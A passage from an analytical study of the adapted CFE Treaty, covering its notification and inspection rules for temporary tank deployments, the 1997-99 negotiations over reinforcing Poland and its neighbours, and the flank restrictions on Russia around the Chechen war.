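The adapted treaty set no time limit on temporary deployments, so the other parties had to rely on information to restrain a long one. A state above its territorial ceiling had to report the excess, explain it and, in most cases, admit foreign inspectors while the excess lasted. Most of the rules are in the protocols on information exchange and inspection, which Lachowski counts as taking up about 80 of the agreement's 108 pages.

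Poland's territorial ceiling is 1,730 tanks. Suppose it has 1,600 of its own tanks at home, and an ally sends 400 more on 1 March because of a crisis. Poland then has 2,000 tanks on its territory, 270 above the ceiling. This counts as an exceptional temporary deployment because the excess is more than the basic allowance of 153 but less than the exceptional allowance of 459. The example assumes that all 400 tanks arrive on 1 March and that the force's ACVs and artillery fit under Poland's other two ceilings.

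### Notices to the other parties

Under the OSCE text, Poland and its ally must each notify all the other parties no later than 1 March, the day the excess begins. Poland's notice gives the name and purpose of the operation, its estimated duration, the states involved, the number of tanks above the ceiling and the area of deployment. The ally's notice gives only the number of its tanks above the ceiling and the area of deployment. Neither state has to give advance warning, so a neighbour might first hear of the deployment as the tanks cross the border.

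The first notices cover the 270 tanks above the ceiling. The other 130 visiting tanks fill Poland's headroom. Under a separate rule, Poland must tell the other parties how much headroom it has authorised the ally to use, and for how long, no later than the day the authorisation takes effect.

By 22 March, 21 days after the excess began, both states must send fuller information. Poland updates its first notice and adds the geographic coordinates of the deployment area. The ally reports all its tanks, ACVs and artillery in the operation, their purpose and their expected length of stay. It also identifies the units and where they came from. An inspector who finds empty tank sheds at a unit's home base can then compare the number of missing tanks with the number reported to be in Poland.

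Updates follow every 90 days until the excess ends. The protocol does not specify whether the 90 days run from the start of the excess or from the previous notice. If they run from 22 March, the first update is due by 20 June.

Between updates, each state has five days to report a cumulative increase of 30 tanks, 30 ACVs or 10 artillery pieces over the numbers it last gave. Because the increase is cumulative, the ally cannot avoid reporting by sending tanks ten at a time. The duty also applies to Poland's figure for the whole excess. If three allies each sent 20 more tanks, none of them would reach the threshold alone, but Poland would have to report an increase of 60.

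There is no matching rule for reductions. If the ally withdrew 200 tanks in mid-April, the excess would fall to 70, and the other parties might not find out until the next scheduled update. Poland must also give notice when the number of tanks on its territory is back within the ceiling, but the protocol sets no deadline for this notice.

The parties can also cross-check the numbers. Four times a year, every state reports how many of its own tanks, ACVs and artillery pieces are on each territory, and every host reports the totals on its own territory. Poland and its ally would both have to report their figures for 1 April by the end of that month, and the two sets should match.

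Exercises require much more warning. For an exercise that would take Poland above its ceiling on 1 March, the host and the participants must give notice 42 days ahead, by 18 January. The notice must include the coordinates of the exercise area, the units taking part, and the expected dates of arrival and departure. The other parties would have most of the details before an exercise began, but might wait three weeks for the same details about a deployment.

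The difference is reasonable, since governments know in advance when they will hold an exercise but not when a crisis will occur. But it gives a government that wants to surprise its neighbours a reason to call a planned exercise a deployment. If the force were within the basic allowance, the host could do this without claiming that anything unusual had happened.

### The report and the conference

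By 22 March, Poland and its ally must also submit an explanatory report to the Joint Consultative Group, with updates every two months. The treaty does not prescribe the report's contents, and the Group's only stated task is to "receive and consider" it. Still, the requirement comes close to a duty to justify a long stay, because a host that keeps extending a deployment has to keep explaining it to delegations that can question its account.

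Because the deployment is exceptional, Poland and its ally must also explain it at a conference of all the parties. Once Poland gives notice on 1 March, the Netherlands, as depositary, must convene the conference by 8 March. It lasts up to 48 hours unless all the parties agree otherwise, so either Poland or its ally could block an extension.

The chairman of the Joint Consultative Group must then inform the OSCE's Permanent Council and its Forum for Security Co-operation, which include governments outside the treaty. Lachowski counted 55 OSCE members in 2002. Thirty were parties to the treaty, and the other 25 included Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states.

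The conference has no stated power to end the deployment, and it meets too early for the other parties to test the explanation properly. On 8 March they may have only the first notices, without coordinates or a list of units, and no inspector will have visited the area. They can question Poland and its ally but have little information to check the answers against.

A dissatisfied neighbour could also ask for an extraordinary conference, which must open within 15 days of the request and can last three weeks, or longer if the conference so decides. If the neighbour asked on 10 March, the conference could open as late as 25 March. The fuller notices would have arrived by then, and the delegates could still be meeting when the first inspectors returned from Poland. Under Article XXI, the delegates would consider the circumstances and the effect on the treaty, but they too would have no stated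 power to order the tanks out.

### Inspections

The original treaty provided for inspections of declared military sites, and Lachowski lists designated-area inspections among the adapted treaty's additions. In these, the inspectors choose a wide stretch of territory to inspect, and the host cannot refuse the inspection.

If 1 March counts as day 1, Poland must accept the first inspection from day 27 (27 March), a second from day 75 (14 May), a third from day 180 (27 August) and another after every further 90 days. These are the earliest dates for each inspection.

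| | Exercise | Basic deployment | Exceptional deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 42 days before the excess | By the day the excess begins | By the day the excess begins |
| Fuller information | Corrections by the day the excess begins | Within 21 days | Within 21 days |
| Regular updates to all parties | None | Every 90 days | Every 90 days |
| Report to the Joint Consultative Group | Required, with no deadline | Within 21 days, then every two months | Within 21 days, then every two months |
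| Automatic conference | No | No | Within seven days of notice |
| Designated-area inspections | One, if the excess lasts more than 21 days | From days 30, 90 and 180, then every 90 days | From days 27, 75 and 180, then every 90 days |

The larger allowance brings little extra inspection. A host with up to three times as much additional armour must accept the first inspection only three days sooner and the second 15 days sooner. From the third inspection onwards the schedules are the same, and each allows five inspections in the first year.

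Inspectors can visit an exercise earlier than a crisis deployment. If the exercise keeps the host above its ceiling for more than 21 days, an inspection can take place from seven days after the notified start of the excess. If it lasts long enough to become a deployment, a second inspection can follow from day 60. The negotiators may have allowed more time for deployments because a crisis force could still be arriving in its first weeks, and because a host would be reluctant to receive inspectors at that stage from the state it was worried about.

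That state could well be on the team. Any party may take part except the host and states with treaty equipment on the host's territory, and the protocol makes multinational teams the general rule. Governments that want to join the first inspection in Poland must give notice by 10 March, nine days after the excess began. They then have three days to agree on the team's composition and which state will lead it. Russia could therefore join or even lead an inspection of forces sent to defend Poland against it. Poland could have individual Russians removed from the list of inspectors but could not exclude Russia.

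The inspection team can have 20 members. If many governments are interested, it can instead have five inspectors from the leading state and one from each of the others. If one ally had forces in Poland, 28 parties would be eligible, so the team could have up to 32 members. Poland would pay for the inspection.

Poland receives at least 36 hours' notice of the team's arrival but does not know where the team will go. The inspectors name their area between one and 16 hours after reaching the country, and Poland normally has nine hours to get them there. The area can be as large as 10,000 square kilometres, about 3 percent of Poland. At least a quarter of it must overlap with the zone Poland reported, so the inspectors can use the rest to look for tanks outside that zone. They can spend 72 hours in the area, split into four groups and make up to seven hours of helicopter flights. By comparison,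 the treaty's challenge inspections cover at most 65 square kilometres, and the host can refuse them.

The host can bar inspectors from sensitive points, although it must declare any tanks, ACVs or artillery inside them. It can also delay the whole inspection because of *force majeure*, meaning events beyond its control. It must then explain the delay in writing and estimate how long it will last, but the protocol sets no maximum. A government facing an imminent attack would have a plausible case for a long delay.

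Even a fully cooperative inspection of a designated area cannot confirm the size of an excess, because the excess is the difference between a national total and a ceiling, and the inspectors see only one area. Suppose Poland had 1,700 tanks of its own instead of the 1,600 it reported. The true excess would be 370, but inspectors who counted 400 allied tanks in the deployment area would confirm the ally's declaration without discovering Poland's extra 100. Poland must brief the team on the totals for its whole territory, but other parties could test those figures only through the quarterly data and inspections elsewhere in the country.

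The leading state must make the inspection report available to any party that asks for it. Publishing the findings requires only the leading state's consent, so Poland could not prevent it.

### The conflict between "and" and "or"

Article VII uses "and" where Article XXI uses "or". This difference could determine whether Poland faces an automatic conference, because Poland is above the basic figure only for tanks. On a literal reading of Article VII, Poland could host 459 extra tanks, 723 extra ACVs and 140 extra artillery pieces without an automatic conference.

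The "and" also appears in the Dutch government's treaty series, so it is not a typing error in the OSCE's copy. The series prints it in both the agreement, in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot herziening van het Verdrag inzake conventionele strijdkrachten in Europa* (2001), and the consolidated treaty text, in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa* (2001).

Even so, the literal reading would have odd results. If Poland had 150 extra tanks on a deployment and ten more on an exercise, any party could ask for a conference, but Poland could avoid one by hosting 459 on a deployment alone. The information protocol also uses "or" where it requires the host to report that a deployment has passed the basic level, and that report triggers the conference.

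However, "or" causes a problem in the inspection protocol, where the schedule for basic deployments applies to an excess "at or below" 153 tanks, 241 ACVs "or" 140 artillery pieces. A force with 270 extra tanks and no extra artillery is below the artillery figure, so a literal reading would make it both basic and exceptional. The sensible reading is that a deployment is basic only if it is within all three figures and exceptional if it exceeds any of them.

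The "and" would probably have done little practical harm. Article XXI, which instructs the depositary to convene the conference, has the stricter wording. If the Netherlands, as depositary, had hesitated, any party could have demanded an extraordinary conference, though the wait would have been up to 15 days instead of seven.

### The exemption for declared basic deployments

The other weak point affects only basic deployments. Suppose the ally sends 280 tanks instead of 400, which puts Poland 150 above its ceiling. If the exemption for equipment declared in the annual data exchanges applies, Poland and its ally can skip the 21-day notices and the 90-day updates, and Poland does not have to accept designated-area inspections.

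Even with the exemption, both states would have to give notice on the first day and report later increases, and Poland would have to report the end of the excess. The explanatory report to the Joint Consultative Group and its two-monthly updates would also still be required. The deadline for that report refers to the 21-day notices, which the exemption removes, so it is unclear when the report would be due beyond "as soon as possible". Inspectors could also visit the force under the ordinary rules for declared sites, but those visits, unlike designated-area inspections, count against an annual quota equal to 20 percent of a state's inspectable units and sites.

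Poland probably could not use the exemption. All of the equipment has to appear in the data exchange held 30 days after the adapted treaty enters into force and in every annual exchange after that. Tanks that arrived years later could not have been in the first exchange. Read literally, the exemption covers only forces that were already in place when the treaty took effect. It would have suited the Russian bases in Georgia much better than a new deployment in Poland.

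The literal reading is more convincing, because the negotiators could have referred to the annual exchanges alone if they had wanted the exemption to be open to everyone. A looser reading would let any basic deployment qualify for the exemption once it appeared in an annual exchange. Poland would still have to wait for the exchange on 15 December, by which time other parties could have carried out inspections from 30 March, 29 May, 27 August and 25 November.

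There is a reasonable case for this exemption. Once a unit has stayed at the same declared site for a year, other governments know where it is and can inspect it like any other unit, so repeated searches of the surrounding countryside would add little. But the exemption also reduces scrutiny of the longest stays, which are the hardest to defend as "temporary". Only the two-monthly reports would regularly require the host to explain why the force was still there.

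### Exposure without a veto

In a statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE Treaty Amended Against Background of War in Chechnya* (1999), the Clinton administration's State Department promised that the agreement would provide "significantly more information on military forces". It also assured the Senate that the treaty protected NATO's "essential military flexibility", including for crisis management. Requiring every party's consent to deployments would have been incompatible with that flexibility, because Russia could then have blocked the reinforcement of Poland during a crisis between the two countries.

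The reporting and inspection rules would have been most useful against a government that wanted to hide the size of a deployment. Poland and its ally would have had to give figures on the first day and name the units three weeks later. If they had understated the visiting force, inspectors from other countries might have exposed this within the month. Nor could they have doubled the force in secret, because every 30 additional tanks would have required a new notice.

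The same rules could also help a host with nothing to hide. A neighbour that feared 400 tanks were the start of a much larger build-up could send its own inspectors to look for more tanks. In a crisis, Poland's assurances alone would probably not convince the neighbour, but a count by a team that included its inspectors might.

A government willing to accept criticism could continue the deployment. Even if every other delegation objected at the conference on 8 March, Poland could accept another 189 tanks the following week and remain within its allowance. Its only new obligation would be to report the increase within five days. The earliest inspection would be on 27 March, too late to warn of an attack in the first weeks.

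Disclosure also carries a military risk. By 22 March, Poland and its ally would have to give every party, including a potential attacker, the coordinates of the deployment area and the names of the units. Governments can accept this in calm periods, when the information is of little use to an enemy. As Poland came closer to war, it would have stronger reasons to withhold the details or claim *force majeure*.

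The biggest limitation is that designated-area inspections depend on the host and the sender reporting the excess. The inspection protocol provides for them "in response to the notification" of an excess. If Poland and its ally reported nothing, the other parties would have to rely on the quota of site inspections, challenge inspections that Poland could refuse, and their own intelligence. A state that concealed an excess would therefore face weaker inspections than one that reported it.

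Requiring separate notices from the host and the sender offers some protection against concealment, particularly if the host is reluctant and wants others to know what is on its soil. It does not help when both governments want secrecy, or when Russia or Ukraine exceeds a territorial subceiling with its own forces, because that state then sends all the notices itself.

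## The bargain over reinforcing Central Europe

The governments that negotiated the exceptional allowance between 1997 and 1999 disagreed most over the reinforcement of Poland and its neighbours. Russia wanted a guarantee that NATO's enlargement would not bring Western armour closer to its border. NATO wanted to hold exercises with its new members and defend them in a crisis, and the new members wanted the same protection as the old ones. The parties agreed to low permanent ceilings in Central Europe and allowed temporary deployments to exceed them by a large margin.

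### Opening positions in 1997

Russia first asked for much more than a limit on temporary deployments. According to Zellner and Dunay's earlier account of the talks, *When the Past Meets the Future* (1998), it proposed to ban the stationing of forces in any foreign country where none had been stationed on 16 November 1995. The ban would have kept NATO forces out of Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary but let Russian forces stay in Armenia, Georgia and Ukraine. Russia also wanted a collective cap on the weapons of any military alliance, defined so that it applied only to NATO.

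Russian officials argued that the end of the Warsaw Pact had left Russia facing a larger alliance and that NATO enlargement would widen the gap. In *NATO and Russian Approaches To Adapting the CFE Treaty*, the American colonel McCausland thought this fear exaggerated. By his figures, NATO's 16 members and the three states it had invited held 66,647 pieces of treaty-limited equipment at the start of 1997, well below the 78,800 that the 1990 treaty allowed the 16 members alone. But Russia held only 25,453, so a Russian planner could accept his figures and still worry.

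On 20 February 1997 NATO made its own proposal, which introduced the national and territorial ceilings and a special zone where the territorial ceilings could not rise. The zone covered Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Belarus, the Kaliningrad oblast and most of Ukraine. Michael Guhin, a US arms control official, said at a briefing reported in Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE review* (1997) that the aim was to assure Russia that NATO "will not take advantage of its extension". The same proposal let states exceed their territorial ceilings for exercises and temporary deployments.

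The Central European candidates accepted the zone in public because they still hoped to be invited to join the alliance. Zellner and Dunay report that the candidates had substantial reservations in private. They thought the zone would single them out as a special class, and they worried about having too little military flexibility. Poland agreed only on condition that the zone also covered Belarus, Ukraine and Kaliningrad. Ukraine thought this looked like a buffer zone, and Russia did not want its own territory included in an arrangement meant to reassure it. Boese's *CFE Parties Agree on 'Basic Elements' For Negotiating Adaptation Accord* also notes Russia's objection to including Kaliningrad.

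On 29 May 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told NATO's foreign ministers that the treaty must not "relegate any future members to second class status". NATO would owe Poland the same defence as Germany, but tight ceilings would allow its members to send far less equipment to Poland.

Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary, unlike Europe as a whole, had almost no unused allowance for tanks, the category that mattered most for heavy reinforcement. According to McCausland's figures, Poland had 1,729 tanks in January 1997 and an entitlement of 1,730, so a territorial ceiling set at its entitlement would have let it host one allied tank. The Czech Republic could have hosted five and Hungary 38. There was more room for ACVs, at least in Poland, which was 728 below its entitlement.

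At the end of May, Russia softened its position. It said it would consider a "strictly limited" stationing of forces in countries that had none, and it agreed to discuss ways of temporarily exceeding the ceilings. It initially had in mind limiting stationed forces to 5 percent of the national ceiling, while the United States favoured 20 percent. If the percentage referred to the host's ceiling, Poland could have hosted 86 foreign tanks under the Russian figure and 346 under the American one. Russia soon dropped the idea. Zellner and Dunay presume it was thinking of the Caucasus, where such a limit could have applied to its own troops.

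Russia hardened its line again in June, but gave up its demand for a collective cap on NATO when Albright met the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, in St Petersburg on 12 July. That opened the way to the basic elements of 23 July, the agreed outline of territorial ceilings with temporary exceptions. The *Decision Adopted by the States Parties* made any additional limits on stationed forces conditional on first working out rules for temporary excesses "to the satisfaction of all States Parties". Poland tried and failed to remove the option of such limits and a reference to Central and Eastern Europe.

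### The deadlock of 1998

The talks then stalled for almost a year, mainly because NATO members disagreed with one another. According to Dunay and Zellner, the United States, supported by Britain, Spain and to some extent Poland, wanted wide freedom to move forces. Germany and other members thought that so much freedom would destroy the stability the new ceilings were supposed to bring. Dunay and Zellner attribute the American position partly to a growing minority in Congress sceptical of conventional arms control, and to Pentagon officials who saw it as a needless restriction on military options.

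NATO offered to lower its ceilings during this period, but the offer did not address the dispute. In December 1997 its members presented provisional figures about 10 percent below their existing entitlements, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Proposes Lower CFE Ceilings Not Requiring Actual Force Cuts*. Their actual holdings were already 29 percent below those entitlements. Lower totals for the whole alliance also would not prevent it from concentrating forces in one country.

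On 22 June 1998 (23 June according to the Arms Control Association), NATO proposed the basic and exceptional allowances at the sizes that later went into the treaty. The United States had largely won the argument within the alliance. The proposal excluded flank states from the exceptional allowance, and Romania feared that this would hurt its chances of joining NATO. The alliance denied that it would, but Romania's complaint suggests that some governments saw the right to large reinforcements as a mark of full membership.

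Russia accepted the basic allowance but rejected the exceptional one, which could have brought the equivalent of two NATO divisions into each new member state. Exceptional deployments accounted for 1,377 of the 1,799 extra tanks in Admiral Kuznetsov's worst case for Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary. But Russia wanted larger temporary deployments allowed on the flank, where it might need them itself. In the summer of 1998 its chief negotiator, A.V. Grushko, called on NATO to drop the tighter limit there, as the Arms Control Association (1998) reported.

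On 6 October 1998 Grushko made an offer that brought the two sides much closer. Russia would accept twice the basic allowance (306 tanks, 482 ACVs and 280 artillery pieces), provided that states used their headroom, and might discuss exceptional deployments under certain conditions. The two sides were still one basic allowance, or about a brigade, apart in each country.

Germany tried to close the gap by measuring exceptional deployments from a country's actual holdings instead of its ceiling. If Poland had kept 1,500 tanks, it could have had at most 1,959 on its territory in a crisis, compared with 2,189 under NATO's proposal. The United States and some smaller allies blocked the idea because they feared it would limit their options for reinforcement. Their concern was reasonable, because a country that cut its army to save money would also have lowered the total force permitted for its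 defence.

Germany obtained only a non-binding promise of restraint from NATO in December 1998. At a meeting in Oslo that month, Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, repeated the demand that the talks finish before the three candidates joined NATO. The Arms Control Association then expected them to join in April 1999. Lachowski, in *Conventional arms control*, describes the talks in 1998 as "deadlocked by controversy".

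### The decision of 30 March 1999

Dunay and Zellner saw three options: NATO could reduce the allowances for everyone, individual countries could give up part of theirs, or the new members could lower their permanent ceilings so that the same allowance would be added to a smaller base. The United States ruled out the first. Germany tried to persuade Poland to accept a smaller exceptional allowance, but the United States objected to that too and preferred that the new members lower their ceilings.

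Poland had strong reservations about lowering its ceilings. It agreed only after Belarus gave up a planned 20 percent increase in its own territorial ceilings and Russia declared that it did not want to station additional forces in Kaliningrad and Pskov. The parties could then adopt the decision of 30 March 1999, a political agreement that settled most of the main issues and left the drafting for later.

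Under the bargain, Russia accepted the exceptional allowance in full. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia agreed to reduce their territorial ceilings by a combined 1,700 pieces of equipment, and they joined Belarus, Germany and Ukraine in promising not to raise their ceilings. Germany's participation made the freeze easier for Poland to accept, because an established NATO member had taken on the same restriction. Russia also gained room for more armored combat vehicles on its flank in a separate deal.

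Russia missed its deadline and agreed only after the three new members had joined NATO on 12 March, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The Arms Control Association attributed Russia's concession on exceptional deployments partly to the promised cuts, which "eased some of Moscow's concerns".

Western governments emphasised what they had kept. President Clinton's statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE Treaty Discussions* (1999), welcomed an agreement that would make the new members "full military partners". The British defence ministry praised the agreement's "necessary flexibility" for responding to crises.

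In May 1999, negotiators described to RFE/RL a stricter rule on exercises than the one their governments later signed (*Russia*, 1999). They said foreign equipment above the ceilings would have to leave after 42 days and that one exercise could not immediately follow another. NATO's negotiators said they had insisted on this because Soviet forces had held prolonged manoeuvres around Poland during the Solidarity crisis of the early 1980s. The signed text lets the equipment stay beyond 42 days as a temporary deployment. Either the negotiators softened the rule over the summer or RFE/RL simplified it.

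### What the Central European states promised

The four states set out their cuts in statements attached to the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999). They would sign the treaty with their existing entitlements as ceilings and reduce them afterwards.

| State | Ceiling at signature (tanks / ACVs / artillery) | Promised ceiling (same order) | Deadline | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
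| Czech Republic | 957 / 1,367 / 767 | 795 / 1,252 / 657 | 2002 | 387 |
| Hungary | 835 / 1,700 / 840 | 710 / 1,560 / 750 | 2002 | 355 |
| Poland | 1,730 / 2,150 / 1,610 | 1,577 / 1,780 / 1,370 | 2003 | 763 |
| Slovakia | 478 / 683 / 383 | 323 / 643 / 383 | 2003 | 195 |

The cuts came out of the equipment that the 1990 treaty required states to keep in storage. Under the March decision, a state could move one stored item into an active unit for every four it gave up. In line with this rule, the Czech Republic would give up 162 of the 203 tanks in its storage allowance and move the other 41 to active units, so its army could have had more active tanks than before.

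Boese writes that the new NATO members would have to destroy equipment to meet their promises, whereas the much larger American reduction existed only on paper. This is true of tanks, since Poland and the Czech Republic had been almost at their limits, but less so of Poland's ACVs, which made up nearly half of its total cut. Poland had only 1,422 ACVs in 1997, already well below the promised ceiling of 1,780. A European negotiator told RFE/RL that the new members had been planning reductions anyway, because NATO wanted smaller and more mobile forces from them than the Warsaw Pact had wanted.

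All four states expressly kept the right to host the full exceptional allowance. Poland claimed "immediate and full access" to it even before lowering its ceilings. According to Dunay and Zellner, Russia had cared about a promise by the three new NATO members to measure such deployments from their actual holdings, rather than from their ceilings, until the adapted treaty entered into force. Poland's statement is compatible with that promise because it gives the number of tanks Poland "may host" in the interim without saying that they would be above the ceiling. The Czech and Hungarian statements, however, measure the allowance from the ceiling.

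The promises also had conditions. The Czech and Hungarian cuts would take effect only after the "successful and satisfactory conclusion" of the adaptation process. Poland's cuts depended on restraint by its neighbours, and it tied its freeze to Russian force levels in Kaliningrad and to the ceilings of Belarus. The exceptional allowance, by contrast, was in the treaty itself. Until the four states formally lowered their ceilings, Russia would have had only political promises in exchange for accepting a legal right to reinforce those states.

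### Russian restraint in Kaliningrad and Pskov

Russia's promise was vaguer than Poland's, which had included figures and dates. In its statement, Russia undertook to show "due restraint" in the region that includes Kaliningrad and Pskov, and said that "in the present politico-military situation" it had no plans to station "substantial additional combat forces" there permanently. The wording closely followed NATO's 1997 pledge about its new members. Russia did not specify what "substantial" meant or what level of forces it was starting from.

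Russia also reserved the option of relying, if necessary, on "operational reinforcement, including temporary deployments", consistent with the treaty. It did not need permission under the treaty to move its own tanks to Kaliningrad, so the reservation mattered mainly because it prevented other governments from treating a temporary build-up as a breach of Russia's political promise.

Under the agreement, Russia could still have increased its permanent forces in the two regions by adding any force it considered less than substantial, or by deciding that the political situation had changed. RFE/RL therefore overstated the agreement when it reported that it would prevent such increases. Poland's best protection was the condition it had attached to its own freeze, which allowed it to seek higher ceilings if Russia built up in Kaliningrad, though only through the slow procedure for permanent increases.

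### How the two sides came out

Dunay and Zellner judged that the settlement was close to the level Russia had called acceptable in October 1998. The tank figures closely match their judgment. The table compares each country's maximum number of tanks under Russia's offer, assuming that Russia was counting from the existing ceilings, with its maximum after the promised cuts.

| State | Old ceiling plus twice the basic allowance | Promised ceiling plus the exceptional allowance |
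|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2,036 | 2,036 |
| Czech Republic | 1,263 | 1,254 |
| Hungary | 1,141 | 1,169 |
| Slovakia | 784 | 782 |
| Total | 5,224 | 5,241 |

Poland's cut of 153 tanks equaled the difference between the Russian offer and NATO's demand. Across the four countries, the final bargain allowed only 17 more tanks than Russia's offer, though it allowed 299 more ACVs and 120 more artillery pieces. NATO got the allowance it had asked for, with the maximum number of tanks close to what Russia had been prepared to accept.

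The researchers also estimate that the cuts and the freeze together offset "a good half" of the flexibility NATO had gained in the region. That seems slightly high. The four states gave up 1,700 pieces under their ceilings and the right to add about 1,800 more over five years. Their exceptional allowances totaled 6,408 pieces. On that count, they gave up about 43 percent of the combined total.

The bargain changed the make-up of the forces as well as their number. Poland would have fewer tanks of its own in normal times, and allies would have to supply a larger share of its maximum strength in a crisis. This was an improvement for Russia, because foreign tanks would take time to arrive and their governments would have to report them. Poland had to trust that the allies would come. It probably would not have accepted the lower ceilings without a large exception, since it was reluctant to accept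 them even with one.

The same exception made the ceilings less reassuring to Russia. The four countries promised to cut their permanent limits by 595 tanks but could temporarily host about three times that number above those limits. NATO governments would decide whether to do so during a crisis, when Russia would trust them least.

Analysts at the time disagreed about how useful the limits still were. Boese called the equal national and territorial ceilings "an important check" on NATO's ground weapons in the new member states. Dunay and Zellner were more critical. They thought the adapted treaty would contribute "barely enough, but not much more" to solving the problems that had led to the talks, and they blamed NATO's internal divisions as well as Russia. They still valued the freeze because it stopped territorial ceilings from shifting east.

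Lachowski emphasises that Poland and its neighbours resisted a formal stability zone, and political declarations took its place. This probably made agreement possible, but it also supports Dunay and Zellner's more sceptical view. Russia came close to its target for the number of tanks, but much of the restraint depended on conditional promises, which any government could drop if it decided that the security situation had changed.

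## The flank restrictions and the test of Chechnya

The March 1999 bargain gave Central Europe the exceptional allowance and left the flank with the basic one. The first conflict to test the limits against a government's wartime needs was on the flank. When Russia signed the adapted treaty in November 1999, it was fighting its second war in five years in Chechnya, a breakaway republic in the North Caucasus. Russia had more armour in the region than the new treaty would have permitted, even temporarily.

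### The clause in the 1990 treaty

Both allowances in the adapted treaty took their figures from Article V of the 1990 treaty, which dealt only with the flank. In the text reproduced by NTI, the article limits each alliance's active units there to 4,700 tanks, 5,900 ACVs and 6,000 artillery pieces. It lets the alliance's members exceed those limits "on a temporary basis" by the amounts that later became the exceptional allowance (459 tanks, for example). No more than a third of each amount could go to any one state, and that third later became the basic allowance.

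The rule became looser even on the flank, because the adapted treaty set no overall limit for the region. Under the 1990 clause, NATO could have sent the full 153 tanks to only three of its four flank members (Greece, Iceland, Norway and Turkey) at once. Under the adapted treaty, it could have sent 153 to each of the four, for a total of 612. The limit for the former Warsaw Pact's part of the flank would have risen from 459 to 1,071, with 153 each for Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Georgia, Romania and the restricted areas of Russia and Ukraine.

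Under the 1990 clause, the sender and the host only had to report the numbers by the start of the deployment and give notice again within 30 days of the withdrawal. They did not have to state a purpose or an expected duration, and the article set no time limit.

The clause on temporary deployments does not expressly require the host's consent either. Article IV forbids a state to station forces in another state without the host's agreement, but the temporary deployment clause lets states deploy into the territory of other members of "the same group". After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's group included Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine. Russia would still have needed their consent under general international law, but the treaty protected them less explicitly against a temporary deployment than against a permanent one.

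### Russia's rights under the 1996 Flank Document

Russia met its overall limits by the November 1995 deadline but not its flank limits. In May 1996 the thirty parties adopted the Flank Document, which shrank the restricted zone and gave Russia until 31 May 1999 to comply. The document, as published in Overheid.nl's *Slotdocument inzake de eerste Toetsingsconferentie van het Verdrag inzake Conventionele strijdkrachten* (1996), also allowed Russia to use the treaty's provisions on temporary deployments "to the maximum extent possible", both inside and outside its territory. For deployments abroad, Russia had to negotiate freely with the host state and respect that state's sovereignty.

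Russia already had the right to use Article V, so the Flank Document's paragraph on it added little in law, but it changed the purpose of a temporary deployment. Article V allowed a limited reinforcement of the flank. The Flank Document made the same clause a way for a country with too much equipment there to get under its limits. Tanks that Russia placed in Georgia could perhaps have counted against the temporary allowance instead of Russia's ordinary limit.

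Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, the four neighbours worried about Russian deployments, each tried to close the opening in a different way:

- Moldova ruled out even a temporary deployment, as it would again in 1999.
- Azerbaijan had no foreign bases and wanted to keep it that way. The conference's chairman stated that Russia's rights to temporary deployments and to transfers of weapons quotas would not apply to Azerbaijan.
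- Ukraine excluded equipment of the Black Sea Fleet's coastal troops that Russia was due to withdraw. It also reserved its own right to make temporary deployments in its part of the flank.
- Georgia insisted on free negotiation and respect for its constitution.

When the four states approved the document in May 1997, some of them went further in their declarations, which are in *Final document of the first conference to review the operation*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Ukraine added that it could withdraw any consent it gave to a Russian presence. Georgia's parliament objected to using temporary deployments as "a means of achieving balance". It wanted the parties to define temporary deployment by purpose, frequency, duration and location. Until they did, Georgia would not negotiate about hosting one, except for peacekeeping and exercises.

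Turkey, a NATO member on the same flank, also asked for clarification, particularly about how long temporary deployments could last. The final document of the 1996 conference committed all thirty parties to examine their different interpretations so that such deployments would "not become indefinite".

Russia saw these deployments as part of what it had been promised. It declared in 1996 that if the other parties had not put the agreed flexibilities into effect by 31 May 1999, it might use other flexibilities that the conference had discussed. In its note of May 1997 it said that the document's viability depended on cooperation in using the flexibilities fully, and that other states' interpretations did not affect its rights. The neighbours were free to refuse a deployment, but Russia could cite their refusal as a reason for exceeding its limits.

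### The US Senate's conditions

The US Senate took up the neighbours' complaint when it considered the Flank Document in the spring of 1997. The committee's resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), made its approval subject to fourteen conditions, three of which dealt directly with temporary deployments.

Condition 2 required NATO's sixteen members to state jointly that the Flank Document gave no state a right to deploy forces temporarily in another state without the host's "freely expressed consent". Article V had not said this explicitly. President Clinton certified on 14 May 1997 that the sixteen had issued the statement.

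Condition 3 required the United States, when it took part in talks between Russia and any of the four neighbours, to protect the neighbour's right to reject a temporary deployment or to accept it with conditions. It also ruled out any reading of the Flank Document that gave a state more rights to deploy than the original treaty had.

Condition 11 led the United States to interpret "temporary" as several months at most. In his certification, published by the White House, Clinton also promised to seek a rule requiring states to declare the origin and destination of temporarily deployed equipment.

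The Senate's order that the US government not help Russia put pressure on small countries was unusual. According to the Congressional Record, one senator asked during the debate why such a condition should be necessary. Some senators suspected that the administration had made a trade with Moscow over NATO enlargement. At an April hearing reported by the Arms Control Association, Joseph Biden asked the administration, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, replied that Russia could use the same flexibilities as every other party but had gained no right to station forces in other countries.

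The conditions dealt with consent to deployments better than with their duration and frequency. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Moldova's foreign ministry told parliament that the conditions met the country's concerns. Georgia got only part of the definition of temporary deployment it wanted. The American interpretation covered how long a deployment could last but not how often deployments could occur, and Russia had not accepted that interpretation.

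The demand for consent reappeared in the adapted treaty two years later. Under Article I of the OSCE text, a host must explicitly consent before foreign equipment arrives, and that consent must remain in effect. The negotiators did not define how often a state could repeat a deployment, though Georgia had wanted them to, and they set no maximum stay.

### More armoured vehicles in exchange for a firm limit

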